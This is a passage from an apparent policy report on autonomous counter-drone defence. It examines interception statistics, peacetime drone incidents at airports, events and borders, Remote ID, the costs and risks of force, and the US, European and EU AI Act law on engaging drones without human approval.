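The armies that supply these figures want to reassure their citizens and allies, and the companies want to sell their products. Individual units also have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine gives them reward points for hits and offers five times as many for a jet, according to a headline that Fenbert's article links to. When two crews fire at the same drone, they may both claim it. To be reliable, the figures would need to be checked against wreckage or video, and the monthly totals do not show how many claims were checked.

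Interception rates also leave out false engagements. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so its defenders rarely meet neutral aircraft, but they meet thousands of their own drones. Russia claims to have shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, and most of those must have crossed Ukrainian-held territory on the way out. If 16,000 friendly drones had passed the defences that month, along with the 6,421 hostile ones, and software with the 99 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent error rate used earlier had chosen every target, it would have made about 6,360 correct engagements and 160 false ones. More than 97 per cent of its engagements would have been correct, compared with 9 per cent for the same software at the peacetime site.

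Ukraine could absorb the loss of 160 drones a month, and the public would probably never hear of it. Ukrainian commanders may know roughly how many drones they lose to their own side, and how many of those losses happen because software mislabelled the drone. Those two numbers would be more useful to anyone planning an automatic defence elsewhere than another month's interception rate.

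## Peacetime experience at airports, bases, events and borders

Ukraine can accept losing some friendly drones because so many of the aircraft in its skies are hostile. In a country at peace, nearly every unauthorised drone over an airport or stadium is flown by someone who means no harm, and many reported drones turn out not to be drones. Agencies count these flights differently, and few record the pilot's intent.

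### Who flies into protected zones

Hobbyists are probably the largest group. *Statement of Christopher Hardee and Micheal Torphy* (2025), made to the US Senate, reports that the FBI detected 1,210 illegally flown drones during 73 operations to protect large events. Agents located the operator in 377 cases and used technical means against 173 of the drones, about one in seven. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation counted 65 conflicts between drones and other aircraft in 2023. It considers most such incidents negligible and gives two teenagers photographing an aerodrome as a typical example.

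Surveyors, film crews and police forces add to the drone traffic, and some hospitals send blood samples by drone. Most of these flights have permission, but the people guarding a site may not know this.

Smugglers break the law deliberately but seldom want to attack the site. US federal prisons reported 23 drone incursions and sightings in 2018 and 479 in 2024. Part of the increase probably reflects better detection, because the prison service installed detectors at 64 of its 121 facilities between 2021 and 2024. Hardee and Torphy describe fatal overdoses from drugs delivered by drones. US officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the Mexican border in the last six months of 2024, according to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). That is almost 150 a day, though the total may include repeat visits and lawful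 flights on the Mexican side.

Some drone pilots are spying, or appear to be. In November 2024 a man flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California for nearly an hour, at an altitude of almost a mile. Detectors picked up the drone, and guards approached the pilot, who had hidden it in his jacket. A weapon might have ended the flight sooner, but it would not have caught the pilot.

Some people also plan deliberate drone attacks. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Tennessee man with planning to fly explosives into an energy facility. In June 2026 they charged five men with plotting to fly explosive-laden drones over a sporting event at the White House, according to *Playbook or Rental* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The cases show that the threat is real, but investigators stopped both plots before they could test a site's defences.

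### Seven hundred drones at the World Cup

During the 2026 World Cup, from 11 June to 19 July, US agencies protected 78 matches in 11 cities. The FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security seized more than 700 drones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts During FIFA* (2026). The widely quoted figure of more than 600 seizures was the total on 4 July, when DroneXL (2026) reported 99 in Miami alone. The FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones by 15 July, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026), so fewer than half of the detections led to a seizure.

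A seizure usually meant taking the drone from its pilot. The FBI's director said his agency "took down" more than 700 drones, but the Miami Herald reports that teams on the ground most commonly went to the operators. According to DroneDJ (2026), officials had dealt with more than 300 drones without using force by early July, but did not disclose how. Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test* describes a similar approach at the Super Bowl. Police drones let agents see a suspected operator within about 60 seconds and determine intent, which radar can't do. Agents could tell a hobbyist filming the sunset from somebody studying the stadium's defences.

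CSIS reports that very few of the drones belonged to malicious operators. By late June, agencies had seized more than 300, with no indication that any had carried a weapon or been part of a planned attack (Field Level Media, 2026). If those 300 were a random sample, fewer than 1 in 100 illegal drones were armed, at 95 per cent confidence. The World Cup result is consistent with the rate of about 1 hostile track in 1,000 assumed in the earlier calculation for a peacetime site, but it can't confirm that rate, because 300 drones are too few and attackers do not turn up at random.

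Officials allowed about 90 seconds after detection to make a decision. The no-fly zones reached 3.5 miles (5.6 kilometres) from each stadium, a distance that a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cross in 280 seconds. In 90 seconds the same drone would cover 1.8 kilometres, so the limit suits a drone that sensors first detect at that range or one launched from a nearby car park.

The organisers also chose equipment that would drop as little as possible on the crowd. CSIS reports that Fortem's interceptor, which catches a drone in a net and tows it away, was the only physical interceptor among the publicly known systems. Sentrycs supplied equipment that takes control of a drone and can land it away from the spectators.

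### Drones that nobody could find

London's Gatwick Airport stopped flights on the evening of 19 December 2018 after staff reported drones, and stayed shut for most of the next day and a half. The closure affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police counted 129 sightings and considered 109 of the witnesses credible. They arrested a couple who had nothing to do with it, and closed the case in 2019. Nobody found a drone, as DroneDJ's *Drones, paranoia, and panic* (2025) notes. The police had also flown their own drones during the search, and accepted that witnesses might have reported some of those.

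A similar incident occurred at Copenhagen Airport on 22 September 2025. Police at first described a skilled pilot flying two or three large drones over the airport for hours, according to Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Officials decided against shooting because the airport was full of passengers and aircraft. Nine months later, police closed the case, unable to confirm or rule out that there had been drones, as Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) report in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. Oslo's airport had also closed on the night of 22 September, and Norwegian police had already dropped their inquiry for lack of evidence (Reuters' *Norway police end Oslo airport drone probe, citing lack of evidence*). In Copenhagen, police sent up a helicopter to look for drones, and a witness mistook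 it for another drone, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026).

Over the next two weeks, Danish military units sent in nearly 200 reports of objects in the sky. The Danish defence command (Forsvarskommandoen) reviewed them in *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026). It concluded from soldiers' observations and technical data that several reports concerned real drones and that others very probably did not. One object might have been a glider. The armed forces had no clear picture of how much drone traffic was normal over their bases, and they posted extra soldiers to watch the sky while reports were increasing. More watchers would have produced more reports even if nothing had changed overhead. Until 29 September, the forces also listed unverified sightings under the heading "drone incident".

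On 28 September, soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 rifle shots at what they took for a drone. Witnesses estimated that it crossed the camp at a height of 150 to 200 metres. The sky was clear, the marksmen were experienced, and they had watched the object for about five minutes. The Danish Defence Command checked the air traffic and thinks it unlikely that they fired at a crewed aircraft. According to Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*, journalists at the Danish broadcaster DR concluded otherwise, because they found that a Norwegian passenger plane was flying over the area at the time, about two kilometres up, with lights and propeller noise that matched the soldiers' descriptions.

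The mistake DR describes is easy to make. An aircraft 26 metres across, seen from 2 kilometres, looks as wide as a 2.6-metre drone at 200 metres. At night, an observer who knows neither the size nor the distance can't tell them apart. A laser rangefinder solves this by measuring the distance, and Forsvarskommandoen includes distance measurement among the capabilities that need attention. If DR is right, the plane was well beyond a rifle's effective range but would have been within reach of many missiles.

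The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 incidents in 11 European countries between August and November 2025. Four involved confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova. At least 14 had another explanation, and about 40 were impossible to verify, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Some of the 40 may well have been drones, because a drone that flies home leaves little evidence. On 26 September 2025, for instance, Danish soldiers used thermal equipment to confirm that drones were over an air base. They tried to jam the drones, with no visible effect.

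Suspected drones have kept closing airports. Paternoster and Schumann (2025) found that drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025, though they counted public reports, which rise with public anxiety. Luxembourg's airport halted flights for several hours on 18 September 2026 (Meduza, *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected*, 2026) and closed again three days later (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings*, 2026). Reagan National in Washington halted flights for only about 20 minutes that week after two pilots reported a drone (Cooper, *Flights stopped at Washington, DC, area airport as unauthorized drone appears over*, 2026).

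An automatic weapon would have been little help at Gatwick or Copenhagen, because it needs a sensor track to engage a target and cannot work from a witness's report. Neither airport had sensor records good enough to locate a drone or show that the sky was empty. Such records could have shortened the closures considerably.

### Two lasers and a closed airport in Texas

In February 2026 the use of a counter-drone laser led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close El Paso's airspace, shutting the city's airport, although no drone was confirmed to be involved. The Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use the laser near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*). The Pentagon and the FAA had planned to discuss its risk to air traffic on 20 February, DW reports,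 but the laser was fired before then. An FAA lawyer had warned for days that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated firing stopped, according to internal emails reviewed by The New York Times.

At 11.30 p.m. on 10 February the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace within 10 nautical miles of El Paso, up to almost 18,000 feet. It gave no notice and made no exception for air ambulances. The closure forced airlines to cancel 14 flights and diverted several medical flights before the FAA lifted it less than eight hours later.

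Accounts differ on what the laser hit. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a drug cartel's drone and announced that "the threat has been neutralized". A US official told NPR (2026) that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. The Associated Press reported later that month that the laser had hit no target.

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles to the southeast, used a laser to shoot down a drone that seemed to threaten them but belonged to CBP. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, dates this to 25 February, while Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, dates it to 26 February. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without disrupting airline flights.

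Nothing in these accounts suggests that software chose either target. The soldiers at Fort Hancock did not know that another agency was flying a drone nearby. A fully autonomous laser would probably have fired too, unless someone had added that flight to its list of permitted aircraft. But a good classifier might have rejected the balloon, because balloons drift with the wind and have no rotors, if its designers had thought to include them.

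The same lack of coordination led to the closure. The FAA could not control when the laser fired and did not yet know what the beam could do to a pilot or an airliner, so the only precaution it could take was to keep aircraft away. A site that fired automatically would create this problem at every engagement unless air traffic control knew in advance where and when it might fire.

The agencies tested the laser together in New Mexico in March. In April the FAA (2026) announced that, with proper controls, the weapon posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the resulting agreement leaves the FAA with oversight and approves use in advance under defined conditions, which reduces the need for emergency closures.

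The Army then used a laser in the Rio Grande Valley, with regular FAA coordination. It shot down three drones on 25 and 26 August, according to CBS News (2026), and eleven within ten days. The Army considered the drone it engaged on 25 August hostile because somebody was using it to directly support activities that physically threatened troops and border officers, as Lopez (2026) reports in *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*. The laser's own sensors could not have made that judgement about people on the ground. Officials did not say at first whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). An automatic defence on a border would need a rule about which side a drone is on before it was switched on.

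The military credits the laser with a 75 per cent fall in suspected drone activity in the valley. But its officials accept that operators may have changed their routes, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. If there were no other hits, the lasers destroyed 12 objects between February and early September, or 13 counting the balloon. Even if all eleven later targets were hostile, one of the 12 (8 per cent) or two of the 13 (15 per cent) were mistakes.

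### Remote ID and permission to fly

Remote ID works rather like a number plate. Most drones heavier than 250 grams in the United States and the European Union must broadcast a message about once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The message gives an identifier, the drone's position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can read it, and the police can look up the identifier in a register.

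In the United States, a drone pilot can request permission to fly near an airport through an app, and software often approves the request within seconds. Drone traffic management also shares planned routes and live positions among drone operators, the authorities and, where the systems are connected, air traffic control. The EU calls airspace with such services U-space. A site connected to these services can compare each radar track with the expected flights.

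| What the site has | Who may be flying | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcast that matches a permitted flight and a radar track | The permitted operator, or somebody copying their identity | Keep watching |
| A broadcast but no permission | Usually a careless pilot | Send somebody to the position in the message |
| A permitted flight but no broadcast | An exempt government drone, or one with a faulty transmitter | Call the operator |
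| Neither a broadcast nor a permission | A light or old drone, a smuggler, an attacker, or no drone at all | Point a camera at it |

These checks remove most cooperative flights from the list of alarms, which leaves more time for the rest. They would also reduce the number of harmless tracks in the earlier base-rate calculation, but they are much weaker at finding attackers.

Suppose a site sees 1,000 drones a year, 10 of them hostile, and all 10 are silent. If 20 per cent of the harmless drones are silent too, the site has 208 silent drones, and fewer than 5 per cent of those are hostile. If only 5 per cent of the harmless drones were silent, the hostile share would still be only about 17 per cent. These inputs are assumptions, but a harmless drone can be silent for many reasons. It may be too light to need Remote ID, its transmitter may be broken, it may be out of the receiver's range,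 or its owner may have ignored the rules. The American register listed more than 791,000 drones in October 2024, and Hardee and Torphy point out that this excludes drones whose owners should have registered them but did not.

A drone that broadcasts its identity and position may still be hostile. Most of these messages carry no proof that they are genuine, so an attacker can send a false position or a copied identity. Radar can expose a false position, but a copied identity is harder to detect unless the real drone is flying elsewhere at the same time.

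### Stopping the drone or closing the site

Even a correct engagement can hurt people. A 900-gram quadcopter that hits the ground at 15 metres per second, a plausible speed for one that is tumbling, carries about 100 joules. Under the FAA's ordinary standard, a drone flown over crowds must not cause an injury worse than that from a 15-joule blow by a rigid object. A net with a tow line prevents the fall if it works.

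Stray rounds travel much farther than wreckage. The 43 shots at Borris went out over a firing range, but rifle bullets can carry about 3 kilometres, far enough to reach a town from most airports. Jamming can disrupt other people's communications, and a jammer strong enough to block a drone's satellite navigation can also block that of an airliner on approach. The benefit of shooting and jamming is also uncertain. During a six-hour alert at one Danish air base, soldiers jammed suspected drones and fired at one with a shotgun, but nobody found a crashed drone afterwards.

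Closing the site is often cheaper. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, cites older averages of €6,600 for an hour's delay to a flight and €17,650 for a cancellation. Cologne Bonn Airport stopped flights for about two and a half hours on 27 November 2026 after a drone report, and 32 incoming flights diverted, 17 of them carrying cargo, according to Airways Magazine's *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*. If each diversion cost as much as a cancellation, the total was about €565,000, not counting delayed departures. At the same cost per flight, the disruption to Gatwick's 1,000 flights would have cost nearly €18 million.

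If shooting at the drone could have ended the Cologne closure immediately, and hitting an airliner would cost €500 million, shooting would be worthwhile only if the chance of hitting an airliner was below about 1 in 900. In practice the saving would be smaller, because an airport has to clear the airspace before it can fire safely, so force can shorten a closure but not prevent it. Controllers also still wouldn't know whether there was a second drone.

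The case for an effector, preferably one that captures the drone, is stronger when the drone is armed or the site can't avoid it. An airport can divert its aircraft, but a power station can't move, and a full stadium takes far longer than 90 seconds to empty.

### The neighbours under surveillance

A defence that runs all year also collects information about people on the ground. Its cameras may film gardens and its microphones may record voices. Radio receivers can locate a drone's pilot, which is why Hardee and Torphy wanted local police to have them, but that location is often the pilot's home. Remote ID gives the same information to anyone with a phone, including people angry about the noise.

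Removing the operator would probably make this intrusion worse. Investigators would depend entirely on recordings, with no person to remember and explain an engagement, and the long test runs described earlier would need months of recordings. A site could limit the intrusion by blanking out windows and gardens in its camera software, discarding sound once it has extracted the rotor noise, and deleting the tracks of permitted flights after a few days. But deleting those tracks would also destroy the data that shows how often the software mislabels harmless flights. As a compromise, the site could keep the tracks and delete the pilots' identities.

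### What already runs without an operator

Detection, tracking and alerts can run unattended at civil sites today. A person still has to respond to the alarm, and at a prison at night that may be a single guard.

In these cases, people still decide whether to use force. Good Morning America (2026) reports that the head of the White House's World Cup task force said new legislation allowed trained local police "to be able to press the button to mitigate drones". On an American military base, CSIS notes, the commander decides whether a drone's behaviour is hostile. The April agreement on border lasers approves the conditions of use in advance but does not leave the choice of target to software.

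No public account of an airport, prison, stadium or border post describes a defence that is allowed to use force without a person's approval. Operating rules for the most sensitive sites are secret, so an exception could exist. It would most likely involve equipment that takes control of a drone, because landing a stray hobby drone does little damage and the manufacturer claims a takeover lasts three seconds, which leaves an operator little to add.

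## The law that governs force against intruders in peacetime

The law is one reason a person still approves the use of force at civil sites. American rules for state and local police require a certified officer to judge each drone and give the command. German, British and Polish law regulates who may act but does not clearly require a person to decide about each drone. Even if national law allowed an automatic defence, European human rights law would restrict it wherever wreckage or stray rounds could kill somebody.

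### Why police rules apply

The law of armed conflict covers fighting between states and sustained fighting with an organised armed group. A hobbyist flying a drone over an airport and a lone criminal with a bomb on a quadcopter are not part of such fighting, so ordinary law applies to them. A soldier in a war may attack an enemy military drone because it belongs to the enemy, but a guard in peacetime needs evidence of what a particular drone is about to do.

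Drones sent by a foreign state are harder to classify legally. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) concluded in *Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (2025) that suspected Russian spy flights would violate international law but would not amount to an armed attack. Some of the lawyers it cites would still allow a proportionate military response, but the government must first establish beyond doubt which state sent the drone. Radar at a power station cannot identify that state, so the site's software would have to follow peacetime rules until a government decided otherwise.

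### Destroying an aircraft

Many legal systems treat a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime unless a statute permits it. In the United States, the maximum sentence for destroying an aircraft is normally 20 years in prison. Gentler methods can also be illegal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), intercepting a drone's signals may breach the Wiretap Act, and hacking into its controls may breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress has exempted particular agencies from these laws, subject to conditions.

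Article 3 bis of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If they intercept one, they must not endanger the people aboard or the safety of the aircraft, but they may order it to land. The member states added the article after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, and it took effect in 1998.

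Article 3 bis does not protect military, customs or police aircraft, so it does not cover a foreign army's drone. It also does not limit the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Lawyers disagree about whether it protects aircraft from their own state, and whether it applies to drones at all. The words "civil aircraft" make no exception for drones, and another article of the Convention deals expressly with pilotless aircraft, but the drafters of Article 3 bis were thinking of airliners. The German bill to let soldiers shoot down drones, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), states that no treaty prevents this.

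### Passengers and the German ruling of 2006

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Germany later passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006.

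One ground was that the constitution did not let soldiers use military weapons when helping the German states in a disaster. The Court relaxed that view in 2012 for events of catastrophic scale. The other ground, which still applies, was human dignity. The passengers and crew of a hijacked airliner are themselves victims, and a state that kills them to save people on the ground treats them as objects. The Court rejected the argument that killing them was justified because they would die within minutes anyway. It also doubted that anyone outside the aircraft could establish in time what was happening aboard. The dignity ground does not protect the attackers, who are responsible for their own situation, or an aircraft with nobody in it.

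The ruling conflicts with the earlier formula for when to fire, which compares the loss from a false engagement with the loss from an intruder that gets through. If enough people were in danger on the ground, that formula would justify shooting down a full airliner. In Germany the comparison is unlawful when innocent people are aboard. A German site would need a prohibition that no calculation could override, such as the earlier rule against engaging anything large enough to carry a person. Assigning a very high value to a passenger aircraft in the formula would not be enough. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar law in 2008.

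### People beneath the drone

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies to force that might kill somebody, even if nobody intends a death. Such force must be "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes. The relevant purpose here is defending a person from unlawful violence.

Suppose the operator of a power station beside a public road sets a cannon to fire at any unauthorised drone that comes within 600 metres and heads for the transformers. The rule fails because protecting property is not one of the permitted purposes. Losing a transformer may endanger lives, for example in a hospital without backup power, but the operator would have to show that. The operator would also have to limit the rule to drones that someone intends to use in an attack, and sensors rarely provide evidence of intent.

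The next question is whether the defender had good reason to believe the threat was real. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the killing of three IRA members by British soldiers in Gibraltar. The soldiers shot them believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control, but there was no bomb in the car. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong.

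Software has no honest belief for a court to examine, so a case about a fully autonomous defence would depend on the planning. The people who set the rule would have to show that they had allowed for its errors. This would be very difficult for a commander who connected the cannon knowing that only 9 per cent of alarms were right, as in the earlier peacetime example.

Whether force is absolutely necessary depends on what else would have worked. Software can check some alternatives faster than a person can, such as whether there is time for a takeover or whether an interceptor with a net is ready. But if a police officer has just found the pilot, the software cannot take that into account unless somebody has built a way to enter the information.

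Whether the force is proportionate depends on how many people the falling wreckage could hit. Suppose wreckage hits a person if it lands within the half square metre around them. In a crowd with one person per square metre, it has nearly an even chance of hitting someone. On land with one person per 1,000 square metres, the chance is 1 in 2,000. The same shot is about a thousand times more dangerous over the crowd, so a rule based only on the drone's position and course cannot satisfy Article 2. A rule that also used a live count of people in the area where the wreckage would fall, which is ahead of the drone rather than directly beneath it, might satisfy it. For a cannon, the count would also have to cover everywhere that stray rounds could land.

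The state must carry out an effective investigation after a death, so the system would have to keep the sensor data, the settings and the exact version of the software that fired.

A rule fixed in advance could pass all these steps if the site can keep people out of the danger area, such as over open water or fenced land, and there is strong outside evidence of a life-threatening attack. Article 2 does not expressly require a person to fire the weapon. Automatic fire over a stadium or a busy road would probably fail these steps for lack of evidence about the threat, as would an officer's decision to fire on the same evidence.

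Article 2 usually does not apply to jamming, because nobody's life is at risk if the drone lands safely or flies home. The owner may still object to interference with their property, or with their privacy if the site intercepts their video. The test for those rights is ordinary proportionality, which a clear published rule can meet more easily than the stricter test under Article 2. But the stricter test applies where jamming could bring the drone down on somebody or disrupt an airliner's navigation, because it then endangers life.

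### Who may act in the United States

In January 2026 the Pentagon released new guidance for commanders of military installations in the United States. Earlier rules had tied defensive action to an installation's boundary. *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* (Smith, 2026) reports that commanders may now act over a wider area and treat an unauthorised flight as a surveillance threat before it reaches the fence. The wider area gives them more time to decide. Trained contractors may support the defence. Smith mentions no requirement that a person approve each engagement; the Pentagon's separate policy on autonomous weapons covers that issue.

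State and local police gained counter-drone powers through the SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025. The detailed conditions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and leave almost no room for autonomy. Certified personnel close to the situation must determine in real time that the drone is a credible threat. They need a current sign that this aircraft poses a risk, and a history of illegal flights at the site is not enough. A certified operator must then personally execute the command. A superior may order the operator to hold back, but may not order an engagement that the operator considers unjustified. The operator must also use the least disruptive means that will work, and must not act if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does.

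These conditions rule out full autonomy. They also rule out human supervision, because the software still gives the command there. Even approving a whole raid at once, which the earlier calculation favoured, would be doubtful. An officer might judge thirty drones already on the screen, but could not authorise the software to engage whatever arrived in the next 90 seconds.

Keeping a person at the console takes a lot of staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, a power station can have a standing operations plan for up to 365 days. But a certified officer would have to be on duty whenever the site might need to use force. With the shifts assumed earlier, each console needs five officers. By 1 July 2026 the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers, enough to staff 12 consoles around the clock.

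The owner of the power station cannot lawfully use these weapons in place of the police. The rule bars contractors from operating them for the police, and Paul Maguire, chief executive of the technology company Knowmadics, points out in Security Management that private operators have no comparable authority. The state and local powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026). They will exist in 2035 only if Congress renews them, and it could change the conditions when it does.

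### Germany, Britain and Poland

German soldiers may defend their own bases against a drone of any origin, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain. Protecting civil sites is mainly a job for the police. In April 2026, for instance, Brandenburg's *Gesetz zum Schutz vor unbemannten Fahrzeugsystemen* (2026) gave the state's police a specific power to use technical means against uncrewed vehicles.

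In Germany, soldiers helping the police could previously force an aircraft to land or fire warning shots, but could not shoot down a drone. The Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026), passed on 26 February, lets them use weapons or jammers to prevent an especially serious disaster. The Bundesregierung explains that the circumstances must suggest an attack on human life or a critical installation, and that force must be the only way to avert an immediate danger. The defence ministry decides whether to deploy the soldiers. It no longer has to consult the interior minister first, and it can delegate the decision.

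That decision concerns the deployment, not each drone. The usual duty to check an aircraft and try to warn and divert it before using force does not apply to drones. The law therefore does not expressly require a person to approve every shot, though its conditions depend on judgements about intent that software makes badly. Members of parliament also want critical infrastructure operators to have powers of their own, according to Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely* (2026).

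In Britain, the Police Act 1997 lets the police, the prison services and a few other bodies use authorised equipment against drones. The Armed Forces Bill, which reached the House of Lords in June 2026, would give defence personnel a similar power at defence sites. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), an official of roughly a chief constable's rank would authorise the use of approved equipment for up to 12 months. A "responsible person" would then have to be satisfied that using the equipment is necessary and proportionate.

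The notes do not specify whether the second decision covers one drone or a whole night. If it covers a whole night, the responsible person could switch on an automatic jammer in the evening and go home. The one-drone reading fits the wording better, because it is hard to judge whether force is proportionate against a drone that nobody has seen. When the government introduced the *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) in the UK Parliament, Defence Secretary John Healey declared it compatible with Convention rights. His statement concerns the Bill as a whole and would not make any particular use of force lawful.

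Polish aviation law allows more people to act. Police officers, border guards, soldiers and members of specialised armed security formations may destroy, immobilise or take over a drone that endangers life or a protected site, or that merely flies in prohibited or restricted airspace. Software could easily apply the airspace condition, but the law does not provide for software to exercise these powers. In September 2025, Lithuania widened its army's power to shoot down drones.

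| Where | Who may act | With what | Does the text require a human decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military installations | Commanders and their personnel, with contractors in support | Counter-drone equipment | Not mentioned in Smith's account |
| US state and local police | Certified officers | Approved technologies | Yes, about each drone |
| German soldiers helping the police | The armed forces, once deployed | Weapons and jammers | For the deployment, but not expressly for each drone |
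| British defence sites, under the Bill | Defence personnel | Approved equipment | For using the equipment, but not clearly for each drone |
| Poland | Police, border guards, soldiers and some armed security guards | Destruction, immobilisation or takeover | Only by implication |

### Jammers and intercepted signals

Permission to stop a drone does not always include permission to interfere with radio. Section 333 of the US Communications Act forbids deliberate interference with licensed communications. On 2 July 2026 the FCC took several steps to help local police use counter-drone equipment. It allowed them to operate approved systems for 180 days and ruled that they may share the federal government's immunity from Section 333, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

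CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the regulator in August to reconsider. It argues that Congress never exempted local police from Section 333, and that only agents of the federal government can share its immunity. If CTIA is right, an officer could meet every condition of the counter-drone rule and still break the law by switching on a jammer. CTIA also wants a "stop buzzer" requirement, under which someone would have to be available to shut down a transmitter that causes harmful interference. An unattended jammer would then need at least a person on call. The 180 days run out at the end of December 2026 unless the regulator extends them.

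Under the July rule, American police can use radar, cameras and microphones without an exemption from the wiretap laws, but may need one for a receiver that intercepts a drone's communications. They must delete intercepted communications within 180 days unless an exception applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). This makes the long tests described earlier harder, because they could take decades at a single site, and after six months the site would have to delete some of its evidence of which tracks were harmless.

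### Who pays for a false engagement

A person injured by a false engagement could seek compensation from the operator, the site's owner, the manufacturer or the state. Operators who act within their authority seldom have to pay damages personally. In Germany the state normally takes over an official's liability, and American officials have broad immunities. If the system has no operator, the claimant therefore loses a witness but seldom a source of compensation.

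Suing the state is easier in some countries than in others. Germany's federal police law compensates uninvolved people injured by police action, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence but not for decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government might argue that choosing a firing threshold is such a decision. States also pay without admitting fault, as when the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

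*Katko v. Briney* (1971) is an unfavourable precedent for a site owner who leaves an automatic weapon running. An Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured a man who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars, and the state's supreme court upheld an award of $30,000 to him. The court reasoned that an owner may not use a device to do what would be unlawful in person. A gun that fires by itself at a boat or vehicle with people aboard would raise the same objection.

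The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets stricter rules for manufacturers of products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires an injured person to prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. Proving a defect may be hard if the maker promised an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and the software achieved it, because the error that caused the injury may fall within that rate. American law gives makers some protection when they follow the government's detailed specifications and disclose the dangers they know about.

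The total cost depends mostly on the error rate. If each wrong cannon shot costs $10 million, as assumed earlier, 100 a year would cost $1 billion, and one every ten years would cost an average of $1 million a year. Maguire writes in Security Management that American policymakers already hesitate to act because a disrupted drone might fall on somebody. A government that wanted an automatic defence could remove much of the uncertainty for victims by promising to compensate them without requiring them to prove fault. It could then recover the money from the manufacturer under the purchase contract.

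### Where the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on use rather than design, so the same targeting software can be exempt at an army base and covered at a power station. Anyone who moves a military system to civil or police work becomes responsible for making it comply.

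Defence software at a power station might count as high-risk under the AI Act, because that category includes safety components used in supplying electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure, which could include a drone defence. If so, people would have to be able to oversee the system effectively while it was running, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. A human-supervised system could meet these requirements, but a fully autonomous one would be hard to reconcile with them. Airport security equipment falls mainly under aviation law, which the AI Act affects only indirectly.

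It is unclear whether the AI Act's exemption for defence covers software used by soldiers who guard a civil event. Under the new German law, the soldiers would be helping the police to prevent a disaster, which is closer to public security than to defence. Their software could therefore come under the Act during the event and be exempt again once they returned to base.

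## The law of armed conflict and the treaty talks

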